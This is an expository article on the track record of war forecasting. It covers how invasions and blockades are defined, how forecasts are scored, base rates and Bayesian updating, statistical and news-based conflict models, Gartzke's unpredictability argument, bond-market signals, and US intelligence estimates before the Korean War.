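# How accurately forecasters have predicted interstate invasions and blockades

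## What counts as an invasion or a blockade, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasters of interstate war try to predict whether one state will send its army into another or cut off another's trade by force. This work became a specialty in the late 1940s, according to *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Grabo, who had spent thirty years doing it for the US Department of Defense. The Soviet blockade of Berlin and other threats of those years prompted American analysts to list what a country does before it goes to war. Scholars now also build statistical models of conflict, volunteers compete in forecasting tournaments, and traders buy and sell contracts on whether an attack will come by a given date. Governments rely partly on such estimates when they decide where to send ships and troops. Some plans for artificial intelligence also depend on them, because China claims Taiwan, where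 factories make most of the advanced chips that AI systems run on.

The percentage of forecasts that were right is a misleading measure of accuracy when most of the events in question don't happen. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows this with figures from Polymarket, a prediction market where each contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that 90.4% of its markets had a price on the correct side of 50% one month before resolution. But 74% of the yes-or-no markets it had settled by September 2026 ended in No, so anyone who always answered No would have been right 74% of the time while missing every event that happened. Invasions are much rarer than most things people bet on, so always answering No would be right even more often for invasions.

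A count also takes for granted that people agree on what happened, and often they don't.

### Invasion

Invasion here means one state sending ground forces into another's territory, without its consent, to seize or control it. Air strikes alone do not count, however heavy, so the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026 were not an invasion. The UN General Assembly's 1974 *Definition of Aggression* similarly lists bombarding a state's territory separately from invading or attacking it.

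The UN text is looser about purpose. *Definition of Aggression*, a United Nations legal note that shares the resolution's title, lists invasion first, "with or without occupation". An army that crossed a border, burned a depot and withdrew would have invaded under the UN's definition but not under the one used here, because it never meant to hold anything.

Covert seizures are harder to classify. A government can send its own soldiers without insignia and deny that they are there, or it can arm local fighters and let them take the ground. Soldiers without insignia are still a state's ground forces, so their arrival to take territory is an invasion even if months pass before anyone can prove who they were. A militia with foreign money and weapons belongs in a different category, and the General Assembly gave the sending of armed bands and irregulars its own entry. Another entry covers troops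 who are already in a country by agreement and break the terms of their stay. If they leave a leased base to seize the land around it, that counts as an invasion because the lease never covered that land.

The outcome of a forecasting question can depend heavily on its wording. On 3 January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, from his compound in Caracas, in an operation that killed 75 people, as Quartz reported. Polymarket had two sets of contracts that might have covered the raid. One required a military offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of Venezuela, according to Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, a page that mirrors the market's data. The other required only that active US military personnel set foot on Venezuelan soil, according to Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?* Under this rule, special forces counted, but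 intelligence operatives did not, and neither did entering the country's waters or airspace. For the 31 January deadline, people traded $8.4 million on the invasion contract and $6.4 million on the entry contract. The invasion contract resolved to No and the entry contract to Yes.

A forecaster who had been fairly sure in December that American troops would go in, and had said 80% to both questions, would have scored well on one and badly on the other. The ruling drew criticism, partly because President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. It was correct by the definition above, since the soldiers came to capture a man and did not try to hold ground. Bloomberg Government's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026), published four days after the raid, described writing rules for messy events as a growing problem for such platforms. Government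 analysts have the same problem, and they usually have no written rule.

### Blockade

Blockade here means the use or threat of force to stop shipping or other traffic to and from a state or through a strait, whether or not anyone has legally declared it. The law of naval warfare uses the term more narrowly. *Blockade* (Heintschel von Heinegg, 2015) defines it as a wartime operation that stops the ships or aircraft of all nations, including neutrals, from entering or leaving an enemy's ports, airports or coastal areas. The blockading power must declare the blockade, notify other states, apply it equally to all nations' ships and aircraft, and use enough force to make it effective. It may not block access to neutral ports.

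People often use the word "blockade" with little regard for its legal definition. Russian warships off Georgia in 2008 kept out only arms and military supplies, and much of the world called it a blockade. Heintschel von Heinegg classes it as contraband control, the interception of war goods on their way to an enemy. In May 1972 American aircraft closed the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong with mines. That operation met most of the legal requirements for a blockade, but the US government did not call it one.

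Lawyers also differ on how tight a blockade has to be. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, defines it as an operation that "completely prevents" movement by sea. Rogiers (2026), in *A Blockade by the Book*, argues that the law requires only a real risk of capture, so a blockade still counts if a few ships get through. This question came up in April 2026, when the US Navy was blockading Iran. The shipping paper Lloyd's List counted at least 26 vessels getting past in the first week, which the Pentagon denied. Many of those ships had apparently crossed the Strait of Hormuz but had not reached the navy's line, a few hundred miles further out. A forecaster who had predicted an "effective" blockade might not have known for weeks whether the prediction had come true.

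An embargo is an order not to trade, which a government can enforce on its own companies and at its own customs posts without using its navy. It comes closer to a blockade if a navy boards foreign ships on the high seas. American practice in 2026 blurred the two. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* counts five blockade-style operations in the conflict with Iran, including one in which the US claimed the right to board any ship under US Treasury sanctions, anywhere in the world outside neutral waters.

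A 2024 study of Taiwan by CSIS, a policy research organisation in Washington, defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control traffic, and a blockade as a military campaign to greatly reduce it. In one CSIS quarantine scenario, Beijing announces new customs rules, its coast guard boards ships that have not filed the declarations, and officials avoid the word blockade. CSIS distinguishes the two largely by who is in charge, but the definition used here depends on what happens to the ships. An operation is a quarantine if ships that file their papers can sail on to Taiwan, and a blockade if force or the threat of it keeps most of them away, whether the navy or the coast guard enforces it. Foreign governments might respond very differently to the two. Only 13% of the American experts CSIS surveyed were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily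 against a quarantine, and the experts were less sceptical that it would do so against a blockade or an invasion.

Closing a strait differs from closing a country's ports because it also cuts off the other countries behind the strait. On 12 April 2026 President Trump announced a "naval blockade of the Strait of Hormuz". Within a day US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had restated the order to say that the navy would stop only ships going to or from Iranian ports, whatever their nationality. Rogiers considers that change legally decisive, since six neutral states have major ports on the Gulf. Iran's own closure of the strait, announced on 2 March, had no such exception. Both operations are blockades in the broad sense used here. But the question "Will the United States blockade the Strait of Hormuz?" would resolve as Yes based on the president's post and as No based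 on General Dan Caine's statement four days later that the action was "not a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz".

### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast "They will attack this spring, in full strength, and have the capital in a week" contains four claims, about whether the attack comes, when, on what scale, and with what result. Some can be right while others are wrong. An analyst who seems very confident in the whole forecast may be confident only that an attack will come. For example, if an analyst gives the attack an 80% chance, and gives each later claim even odds if the ones before it are true, the whole forecast has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

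Scale distinguishes a raid like the one in Caracas from an occupation. Result means who wins and how fast or, for a blockade, whether ships actually stop. Iran declared the strait closed and commercial traffic came to a standstill, but someone could have foreseen the declaration and still doubted that traffic would stop.

Timing may be the hardest of the four. Grabo ranks it among the most difficult parts of warning because troops often reach the border before their supplies do, so warnings based on the most visible preparations come too early. Bad weather, a late unit or a mediator can delay the attack for weeks, and some leaders have not yet decided.

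Prediction markets often list one question with several deadlines, which Fan and colleagues call a deadline ladder. This makes it possible to score forecasts of whether an event will happen separately from forecasts of when. On 21 February 2026, a week before the strikes on Iran, traders priced a US strike by 28 February at 0.20, by 31 March at 0.63 and by 31 December at 0.75. They thought a strike was likely that year, but if it came, they gave it only about a 0.27 chance (0.20 divided by 0.75) of coming by the end of February. Fan and colleagues score a ladder by the logarithm of the probability that traders gave to what happened, so the penalties for the two parts can be added together. With these three contracts alone and logarithms to base 2, the penalty is about 0.4 for doubting that a strike would come at all and 1.9 for doubting that it would come so soon. Most of the error was in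 the date, which the February contract alone would not show.

### Calibration, recall, precision and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event follows about one time in five. Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster had called likely, usually at 50% or more. Precision is the share of warnings that came true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

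Of the Iran ladder contracts still open a week before the strike, 18 paid out because of it. Traders had priced only 8 of those above 50%, so recall was 8 in 18.

If one of ten crises ends in invasion, a forecaster who says 5% every time is off by 0.95 once and by 0.05 nine times. The squared errors add up to 0.925, so their average is 0.0925. A forecaster who says 60% every time is off by 0.4 once and by 0.6 nine times, and scores 0.34. One who says 70% for the crisis that ends in invasion and 20% for each of the others scores 0.045.

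| Forecast | Calls on the right side of 50% | Recall | Precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 1 | no warnings given | 0.0925 |
| Always 60% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.34 |
| 70% for the invasion, 20% for the rest | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.045 |

A low Brier score on rare events means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened. The forecaster who always says 5% makes nine good calls in ten and scores 0.0925, less than a third of the alarmist's score. But a defence minister would have heard the same forecast before the invasion as before the nine crises that ended without one. Someone who knew only that one such crisis in ten ends in invasion, and said 10% each time, would score slightly better, at 0.09.

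The Brier score also treats a miss and a false alarm of equal size as equally bad, but governments rarely do. Grabo suggests that even a 10% estimate of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, made in early December 1941, would probably have been enough to get the fleet dispersed. If a precaution does a tenth as much harm as it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 10%. For a government with that threshold, the forecaster who said 70% and 20% gave a warning in all ten crises, and precision drops from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10. The forecaster who always says 5% gives no warning at either threshold. Recall and precision therefore depend on the probability at which a forecast counts as a warning.

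### One forecast, famous cases and warnings that work

Ten cases are too few to settle much about calibration. Even if the true risk were 5% in every crisis, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one invasion in ten crises. The constant 60% forecast is easier to reject, because if it were right, the chance of one invasion or none in ten crises would be about 1 in 600.

A single case provides far less evidence about which forecaster is more accurate. If an invasion happens, the result favours a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 20% by odds of 3.5 to 1, which is some evidence but not conclusive. If no invasion happens, the result favours a forecaster who said 5% over one who said 10% by only 0.95 to 0.90. Even ten years in a row without an invasion would favour the lower yearly estimate by less than two to one. People who disagree over whether the risk of a particular war is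 5% or 10% a year may therefore never find out who was right.

Pooling many cases is the obvious remedy, but the well-known cases are a biased sample. Disasters such as Pearl Harbor get inquiries and books. Grabo points out that successful warnings can go unnoticed even inside the government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted anything, and many other successes remain secret. If analysts foresaw 15 of 20 invasions, but historians wrote up all five failures and only one success, recall in the published record would be 1 in 6 instead of 15 in 20. The record overstates precision, however, because almost nobody writes a book about a crisis in which analysts raised the alarm and the army went home, so most false alarms are left out. Grabo spent a career in warning, and unseen successes are a convenient thing for a warning analyst to believe in, but the bias is real,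 though nobody knows how large it is.

Famous failures also distort the record. Grabo thinks that in probably every case, someone was right beforehand and was not heeded. That may well be true, but with enough analysts offering opinions, someone will be right by luck. Investigators who start from the disaster will find that person, but they won't look for the others who were just as sure about attacks that never came.

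Some warnings change the outcome they predict. A warning is self-defeating if it leads someone to prevent the event, as when a government hears that an attack is likely and mobilises, and the adversary decides not to attack. In the record, this looks the same as a false alarm. Suppose the risk is 70% if nobody reacts, the forecaster says so, and the reaction cuts it to 20%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.41, worse than the 0.16 expected for someone who had said 20% from the start, even though the 70% forecast was more useful (lower scores are better). A warning can also make an attack more likely, since Grabo notes that a large mobilisation may provoke the strike it was meant to prevent. Forecasters can partly address the problem by giving one probability if the defender mobilises and another if it does not, although only one of the two can be tested.

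Not every false alarm should be excused on these grounds, because any forecaster can claim afterwards that the warning prevented an attack. The supposed attacker may never have planned one, or may only have postponed it. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute, so warnings that were valid when agents sent them came to look like false alarms. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had stopped believing the warnings and did not alert their forces. Historians need the attacker's own orders and minutes to tell whether an attack was deterred, delayed or never planned, and for most recent crises those records remain closed.

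## How often invasions happen, and what statistical models add

A forecaster who knows only that two states are quarrelling can start from a base rate. Finding one for invasions takes some work because the best-known data sets count wars, disputes, crises or land grabs rather than invasions, and an invasion may appear in all of them or none.

### Wars, disputes, crises and land grabs

The Correlates of War project, which American academics began in the 1960s, counts fighting between states as an interstate war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. Battle deaths include only armed personnel, whether they die in action or later of wounds or disease, according to the *HCD codebook*, which documents another set of historical war data. By this rule, 95 interstate wars began between 1816 and 2007, or about 0.5 a year. Of these, 38 began after 1945, or 0.6 a year.

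The list omits many invasions because too few soldiers died in them, including the occupation of Czechoslovakia by the Soviet Union and its allies in 1968, the US invasion of Grenada in 1983, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. It does include the Kosovo war of 1999, although NATO fought it from the air. A threshold based on deaths is most likely to miss invasions that succeed quickly, and a defender would especially want warning of those.

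Sweden's Uppsala Conflict Data Program uses a much lower threshold of 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. Even so, it has recorded no more than two conflicts between states in many years since the Cold War. Border shelling and air strikes can qualify, so these figures don't count only invasions either.

The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, a companion to Correlates of War, include any threat, display or use of force by one state against another. Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, used these data for 1947 to 1989 and kept only pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. A new dispute began in 976 of their 23,529 pair-years (one pair of states in one year), which is 4.1%, or about 23 new disputes a year. Correlates of War lists 29 interstate wars that began in the same 43 years, roughly one for every 34 pairs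 that entered a dispute. The true risk per dispute was somewhat higher, because a war like Korea involved many pairs but counts only once here.

The International Crisis Behavior project counts a crisis when leaders believed they faced a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Roughly a fifth of its crises since 1918 involved full-scale war. That is far more than the one in 34 for disputes, mainly because a crisis must be serious to be counted, while a dispute may be a single threat that was soon forgotten. The project also counts crises that arose during wars already under way, so fewer than a fifth of peacetime crises ended in war.

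The data closest to the definition of invasion used here come from Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, who counts attempts to take territory. The Economist summarised his data as showing that violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year after the First World War to almost none. It added that, in Correlates of War data, no large conquest took place between the late 1970s and Russia's annexation of Crimea. That description has to exclude Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, which lasted seven months.

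Altman argues in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to conquer part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised, unlike attempts to conquer whole states. In *Taking Territory*, a book based on 175 cases, he also describes a change in method. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small region and tries to avoid a war, a strategy he calls the fait accompli. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a question is about a strip of border or a whole country, because the base rates are very different.

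Territory also matters for the choice of cases. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites a review by the political scientists Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans, who report that 85% of fatal militarised conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue. Most large-scale political violence does not involve one state attacking another. The Center for Systemic Peace lists 334 major armed conflicts from 1946 to 2019, or 4.5 a year, but it includes civil and communal wars, so using that figure as the rate of invasion would give an estimate several times too high.

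Nobody has a comparable yearly rate for blockades. The dataset of militarised disputes includes blockade among about twenty military actions, but its main file records only the most serious action each state took in a dispute, so it omits a blockade if the same state went on to attack. It omits mobilisations that were followed by an invasion for the same reason, so it can't show what share of mobilisations ended in one. The dataset lists separate incidents only from 1993 on. Anyone who wants a rate for blockades has to collect the cases by hand and decide whether to count operations like Russia's interception of arms off Georgia in 2008.

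### One pair of states, three base rates

Suppose that on 1 January 1990 someone had asked how likely Iraq was to invade Kuwait that year.

The 29 wars of 1947–89 come to 0.67 a year. About 160 states existed then, which makes some 12,700 pairs, so the chance of war between any one pair in a given year was about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,000. Most of those pairs could not have fought even if they had wanted to. Beck and colleagues give the example of Swaziland and St Lucia.

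Iraq and Kuwait are neighbours, so the pairs that Beck and colleagues kept are a more sensible reference class. Dividing the 29 wars by 23,529 pair-years gives 0.12% a year, or about 1 in 800.

Iraqi troops had seized a Kuwaiti border post in 1973, which counts as an invasion under the definition used here. One invasion in the 28 full years since Kuwait's independence in 1961 gives a rate of 3.6% a year.

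The highest estimate is almost 700 times the lowest, although all of them are calculated correctly. Part of the gap arises because the first two classes count wars and the third counts a small land grab, but most of it comes from which past cases the forecaster considers similar, which is known as the reference-class problem. A narrower class contains cases more like the one being forecast, but fewer events to count. Without the border post, Iraq and Kuwait's own record is 0 in 28, which nobody should have read as no risk.

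Iraq did invade in August 1990, but this is weak evidence for the highest estimate, since the invasion is the reason this pair is in the example. The same method would have produced figures of 3% or 4% for many pairs with one old border incident and no war since, and a fair test would have to include them all.

### Updating on a mobilisation

A forecast starts from a base rate, and Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move it. The rule is simplest in odds. The new odds of an invasion equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more common the evidence is when an invasion is coming than when it isn't.

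As an illustration, if a pair of states had a 0.5% chance of invasion each year, there would be 5 invasions in 1,000 such years. If the attacker visibly mobilised a large force before 80% of invasions, and states also did so in 2% of the other years, for exercises or to frighten someone, large mobilisations would be 40 times as common in years with an invasion. There would be 4 mobilisations followed by an invasion and about 20 in the 995 years without one. An invasion would therefore follow 4 of 24 mobilisations, or about 17%.

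Many people would guess a figure far higher than 17% from evidence this strong, because they notice that armies nearly always mobilise before they invade but forget how many years pass without an invasion, in which an army might mobilise for some other reason. Even so, 17% is more than thirty times the initial estimate, and by the previous section's reasoning about precautions, it could easily justify moving ships or calling up reserves.

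The starting point matters as much as the evidence. Here is the same mobilisation applied to each of the earlier base rates.

| Starting point | Chance of invasion in a year | Chance after the mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of states | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Neighbours and pairs with a major power | 0.12% | about 5% |
| Illustrative figure | 0.5% | 17% |
| Iraq and Kuwait's own record | 3.6% | 60% |

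Two analysts can therefore agree on how to interpret the same satellite photographs and still put the chance of invasion at 5% and 60%, because they started from different base rates. If they don't state those base rates, they will probably argue about the photographs instead.

A second indicator can change the odds again. If field hospitals were ten times as common before invasions as at other times, the probability would rise from 17% to 67%. This calculation holds only if the hospitals are new information. When a big exercise brings out troops and hospitals together, giving both full weight counts the same evidence twice.

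The ratio of 40 could also change, because states choose when to mobilise. If governments learn that massing troops wins concessions, and do it in 10% of years without an invasion instead of 2%, the ratio drops to 8 and the chance of invasion after a mobilisation drops from 17% to 4%.

### What models gain over a base rate

A statistical model estimates a separate base rate for each pair of states. Until the late 1990s the results were poor. Beck and colleagues knew of no statistical model using yearly data that had ever correctly predicted an international conflict with a probability above 50%.

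Most scholars used logit, a method that adds up weighted facts about a pair of states and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A fact such as a shared border changes the total by much the same amount for every pair. Beck and colleagues suspected that this assumption was the problem. They argued that a little more democracy would not change the risk of war between Swaziland and St Lucia, but might sharply reduce it between Iran and Iraq. The effect almost vanishes when it is averaged over thousands of pairs that were never going to fight.

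Their alternative was a small neural network, which combined about 25 S-shaped curves so that the effect of each fact could depend on all the others. They used seven facts: whether the two states were neighbours, whether they were allies, how similar their alliances were, how unequal they were in power, how democratic each one was, and how long they had been at peace. The network has 226 adjustable numbers where the logit has 8, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, they fitted both models to data from 1947–85 and kept back 1986–89 for a single final test.

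There were 84 new disputes in the test years. The logit predicted none of them, because it never gave any pair a probability of 50% or more. The network correctly predicted 14 (16.7%), and wrongly predicted a dispute in about 14 of the 2,398 peaceful pair-years. About half of its dispute predictions were therefore correct, which is very good for events this rare. Both models were still right about the same number of pair-years overall, 2,398 of 2,482, because the network's false alarms offset the disputes it predicted correctly.

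The network was less well calibrated at high probabilities, where disputes in the test years followed less often than it had predicted. De Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski reanalysed the work in 2004 and found that neural networks did not do substantially better than logit or an even simpler method. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*. Beck and colleagues replied in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* that the network improved on logit by as much as logit improved on a model with no theoretical variables. Both sides could be partly right, since logit's own improvement was small.

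Much of the network's skill came from recent history. For a high-risk pair that had been in a dispute the year before, its estimate of the chance of another was almost 80%, while the logit model's stayed below 25%. The network's estimate fell to nearly zero after about a decade of peace. A defence ministry presumably knew already that neighbours who clashed last year may clash again, so it would have learned little new from the network. The predictions were also for disputes, only a small fraction of which became wars.

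The model also had no information about what the two states were disputing. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, argued that most studies left out motives and looked at fixed features such as distance or at things that restrain states. Adding data on contested issues between pairs of states, and on attempts to manage them, improved their forecasts for cases not used to fit their model. One drawback is that someone has to keep the list of contested issues up to date.

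Some 85% of fatal conflicts involve territory, but that figure alone doesn't show how much a territorial dispute should raise a forecast of war, because it leaves out pairs of countries that dispute territory and never fight. If, for illustration, 10% of peaceful neighbours also had such a dispute, finding one would multiply the odds of war by 8.5 and raise a yearly chance of 0.12% to about 1%.

Territorial claims can last for decades, so they are little help in predicting when a war might start. News coverage changes daily, and Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, used a century of newspaper articles to build a weekly index of tension and tested it on all wars since 1900, civil as well as interstate. Conflict-related news rose dramatically before wars began. Using only articles published by that time, the model could predict a war within the next few months "with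 up to 85% confidence", and for wars between states the signal appeared more than a year ahead. The model also had a better Brier score than existing methods.

The conference version of Chadefaux's *Early Warning Signals for War in the News* reports that its model forecast over 70% of large wars, with false alarms in 16% of observations. If a large war followed in 2% of observations, again an illustrative figure, there would be about 1.4 correct warnings and 16 false ones for every 100 observations, so only about 8% of warnings would come true. A government could use such an index to decide which countries to watch more closely, but it could hardly mobilise at every warning.

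Newer models use much more news data. *Catching the trigger* describes one that combines 11 slowly changing features of a pair of states with 268 monthly counts of reported events, from 1995 to 2014. Its training data leaves out many of the peaceful months, which would otherwise far outnumber the rest. This common practice often helps a model distinguish between the two, but it also removes the base rate. If a training set has as many months of dispute as of peace, an output of 50% means only that a pair looks equally like both. With 4.1% of pairs entering a dispute each year, the real chance for that month would be about 0.3%. The output therefore has to be adjusted for the base rate before it is shown to a minister.

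Conflicts that begin after a long peace are the hardest to forecast. Mueller and Rauh (2019) named this difficulty in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. Countries with recent violence are easy to flag, but by then prevention has failed, and a model that relies on past violence misses wars that break out where there has been none. ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts monthly conflict deaths up to three years ahead. Because wars usually continue from one month to the next, such a system can score well without predicting any new wars.

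Mueller and Rauh tried to improve on this in *Using Past Violence and Current News to Predict Changes in Violence*, using text from more than 3.5 million newspaper articles. Their combined model still relied mostly on the history of conflict, but the news helped it predict rare outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. Most of the wars in this kind of data are civil wars. Invasions after decades of peace are so rare that a model has almost no examples to learn from, and a good average score over all conflicts is weak evidence of how well it would predict such an invasion.

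### Gartzke's argument that war can't be predicted

Better data may not help much. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which of them will become wars. The error term is the part of a statistical model that collects whatever the model can't explain.

He started from a puzzle that James Fearon, another political scientist, set out in 1995. War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. If each side knew how strong and determined the other was, they could roughly predict the outcome of a war and agree to it without fighting. So when rational states do fight, it is usually because they have hidden their true strength or determination. They have a reason to lie about these, because a weak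 state that passes for a strong one gets a better deal.

Gartzke illustrated this with two states dividing $100. Each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war would cost state A $20, so A can expect $30 from fighting. State B's cost is secret. Say it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. A demands a share, and B accepts or fights.

If A demands $50, B always accepts, because war would give B $50 minus its costs. If A demands $65, B is left with $35 and will fight if its costs are below $15, which has a 30% chance. A's average result is then 0.3 × $30 plus 0.7 × $65, or $54.50. That is more than the safe $50, so A takes the risk. A war can therefore start without either side making a mistake, even though neither would have wanted it if both had known everything.

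An outside observer sees the same demand and the same public facts whether or not war follows, because the outcome depends on B's secret costs. A visible sign that B is tougher than average doesn't help the observer predict war, because A can see it too and will ask for less. In Gartzke's account, A's demand already reflects whatever is publicly known, much as a share price already reflects whatever investors know.

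Gartzke originally concluded that the chance of war in his example was 50%. Coletta and Gartzke corrected this in *Testing War in the Error Term* (2003). Gartzke had left out A's own war costs when working out how much A would demand. With those costs included, the chance of war is ½ − 10/C, where C is the highest war cost B might face. That gives 30% for C = $50, 25% for C = $40 and zero for C = $20. Coletta and Gartzke concluded that the theory is harder to test than Gartzke had thought, because nobody can measure such costs well enough to know what share of crises should end in war.

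The correction also allows for more accurate forecasts than the coin toss did. If A's cost of war rises from $20 to $40 and nothing else changes, the chance of war falls from 30% to 10%. A's cost isn't secret in this model, so a forecaster who could estimate it would be right to give different crises different probabilities, even without knowing B's secret. Coletta and Gartzke warn that A's costs and the range of B's costs may change together in real crises, which would make the pattern less clear. Still, a well-calibrated forecaster who says 10% for some crises and 30% for others does better than one who says 20% for all of them.

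Gartzke allowed that someone with access to the states' private information might be able to predict war. B knows its own costs, and a spy in B's cabinet might too. His argument therefore limits forecasters who rely on public data much more than it limits intelligence services. It also applies mainly before a government has decided whether to fight. Once a leader has chosen to invade, an army may need weeks to bring up fuel and ammunition, and forecasters can watch it do so. A state that is bluffing can copy some of those preparations, but the expensive ones are less attractive if it doesn't intend to fight.

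The assumption that leaders are rational is even weaker. Gartzke assumes that they may be wrong in any one case but are right on average. If real leaders tend to overrate their armies, an outsider who knows that could predict some wars that the participants would not. Some wars may also start when neither side has private information, because a state's rival is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit that later. Gartzke answered that states would avoid such wars in all but extreme cases because they would have to be long and very damaging, but he didn't count how many had happened.

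A test of Gartzke's argument would take only crises, use public information to forecast which would become wars, and compare the results with those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. If a fifth of crises end in war, that forecaster's Brier score is 0.16, and a model that kept scoring clearly lower on new crises would refute the strong form of Gartzke's claim. The studies described above don't do this. Beck and colleagues predicted disputes, which come a step earlier. Chadefaux compared the run-up to wars with all other periods, most of them calm, so his index may be good for spotting crises but useless for predicting which will end in war, and that would be consistent with Gartzke's argument.

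### Bond markets before wars

Investors lose money when a government they have lent to goes to war, so the price of its bonds should fall as the danger grows. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used bond prices to estimate the risk of war that people at the time perceived before every interstate and civil conflict from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk and react with surprise when war began. Their estimates did not become more accurate over those two centuries, and wars involving democracies surprised them more.

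A fall in prices when war breaks out doesn't by itself prove that investors had misjudged the risk. A bond worth $100 if a crisis passes and $60 if it ends in war would trade at $88 if investors correctly put the chance of war at 30%. It would then fall by $28 if war came and rise by $12 if peace held, so every war would bring a sharp fall even though investors had judged the risk correctly. Showing that they misjudged it requires looking at the crises that passed as well, to see whether the gains were too small to balance the losses. In *Pricing Conflict Risk*, Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) cite Chadefaux's paper on this point and do not accept that price swings after violence show that markets misprice the risk.

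Chadefaux also suggested that forecasting a war can help prevent it. If so, the wars that still happened would disproportionately be ones that few people expected, and bond prices beforehand would make investors look complacent however good they were at judging danger.

Investors have noticed danger in some cases. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) found that Nordic bond yields showed significant increases in perceived war risk around major events before the Second World War. This contradicts the long-held view among Nordic historians that few people in their countries saw the war coming, which would help to excuse governments that mobilised too late. But the rise in yields does not show that investors forecast the invasions of Denmark and Norway, since they may only have gone from thinking war very unlikely to thinking it unlikely.

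For *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (2026), Federle, Greenwood and colleagues assembled more than 300,000 monthly bond prices from over 90 countries, going back to 1822. When one state threatened another with force, the threatened state's bonds fell but the threatening state's did not. Investors evidently take threats seriously, but they trade before they know whether a threat is a bluff. A fall in the target's bonds therefore reflects how much investors fear an attack, and is little evidence of whether the other government has decided on one.

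## Intelligence warnings from Korea to the Yom Kippur War, 1950–1973

Intelligence services try to find out whether another government has decided to attack, while bond traders can only guess. Between 1950 and 1973, American and Israeli analysts usually saw the armies gathering. They were much worse at judging whether a government had decided to attack, partly because the decision could come very late. In 1968, Soviet leaders decided to invade Czechoslovakia two days before their troops moved.

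### Korea, June 1950

*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) traces the CIA's wording from October 1948, when the agency called a North Korean attack "possible" as early as the next year. By the spring of 1950 its monthly reports described the North's build-up but discounted an invasion. On 19 June it called North Korea a "firmly controlled Soviet satellite" that could take parts of the South, but probably couldn't destroy its government without Soviet or Chinese help. The CIA thought Moscow would not give that help because it did not want a general war. The State Department and the armed services agreed. A CIA report of 20 June, which went to President Truman, concluded that the North was able to invade at any time, and it invaded five days later.

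North Korea was "able to invade at any time," but that had been true for a while, and the warning gave Truman no estimate of how likely an invasion was.

The reasoning behind the estimate was partly right, because Moscow did influence the decision to invade. Kim Il-sung had gone there early that year to ask for Stalin's support, and Stalin approved the invasion after Mao had agreed to it. But the analysts wrongly assumed that Stalin would approve only as part of a worldwide offensive, so they looked for preparations in Europe and found none.

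They also had few ways of learning that they were wrong. According to Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025), American codebreakers had made no sustained effort to intercept North Korean signals before June 1950, because the country was too low a priority. Grabo writes that apparent failures of collection sometimes occur because analysts underrated the threat and so never directed their sources at it. The surprise led within weeks to a joint Watch Committee, which met at least weekly to look for signs of attack and lasted 25 years.

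### China's entry, October and November 1950

North Korea welcomed the Chinese troops, so China's entry into the war became an invasion in the sense used here only when they pushed on into the South that winter. The forecasting problem was the same, and the Americans had far more evidence than in June. Rose's dates allow a comparison of American estimates with what China was doing at the time.

| 1950 | American estimate | China's actions |
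|---|---|---|
| 8 September | China could intervene, but there was no direct evidence on whether it would | Troops had been massing near the border since July |
| 6 October | The possibility of intervention was still diminishing | The Party's Central Committee had decided the day before to intervene |
| 12 October | "Not probable in 1950", barring a Soviet decision for global war | The next day the Politburo resolved to go in even without Soviet supplies |
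| 28 October | Only small, independent Chinese units were fighting | Chinese troops had just shattered two South Korean regiments |
| 24 November | China could mount a large offensive, but there was no sign of one | The offensive began that day |

This time the CIA judged Stalin correctly. He feared a wider war and had asked Mao not to attempt a large offensive against American troops. But the CIA still thought the decision was Stalin's, and Mao went ahead with the offensive.

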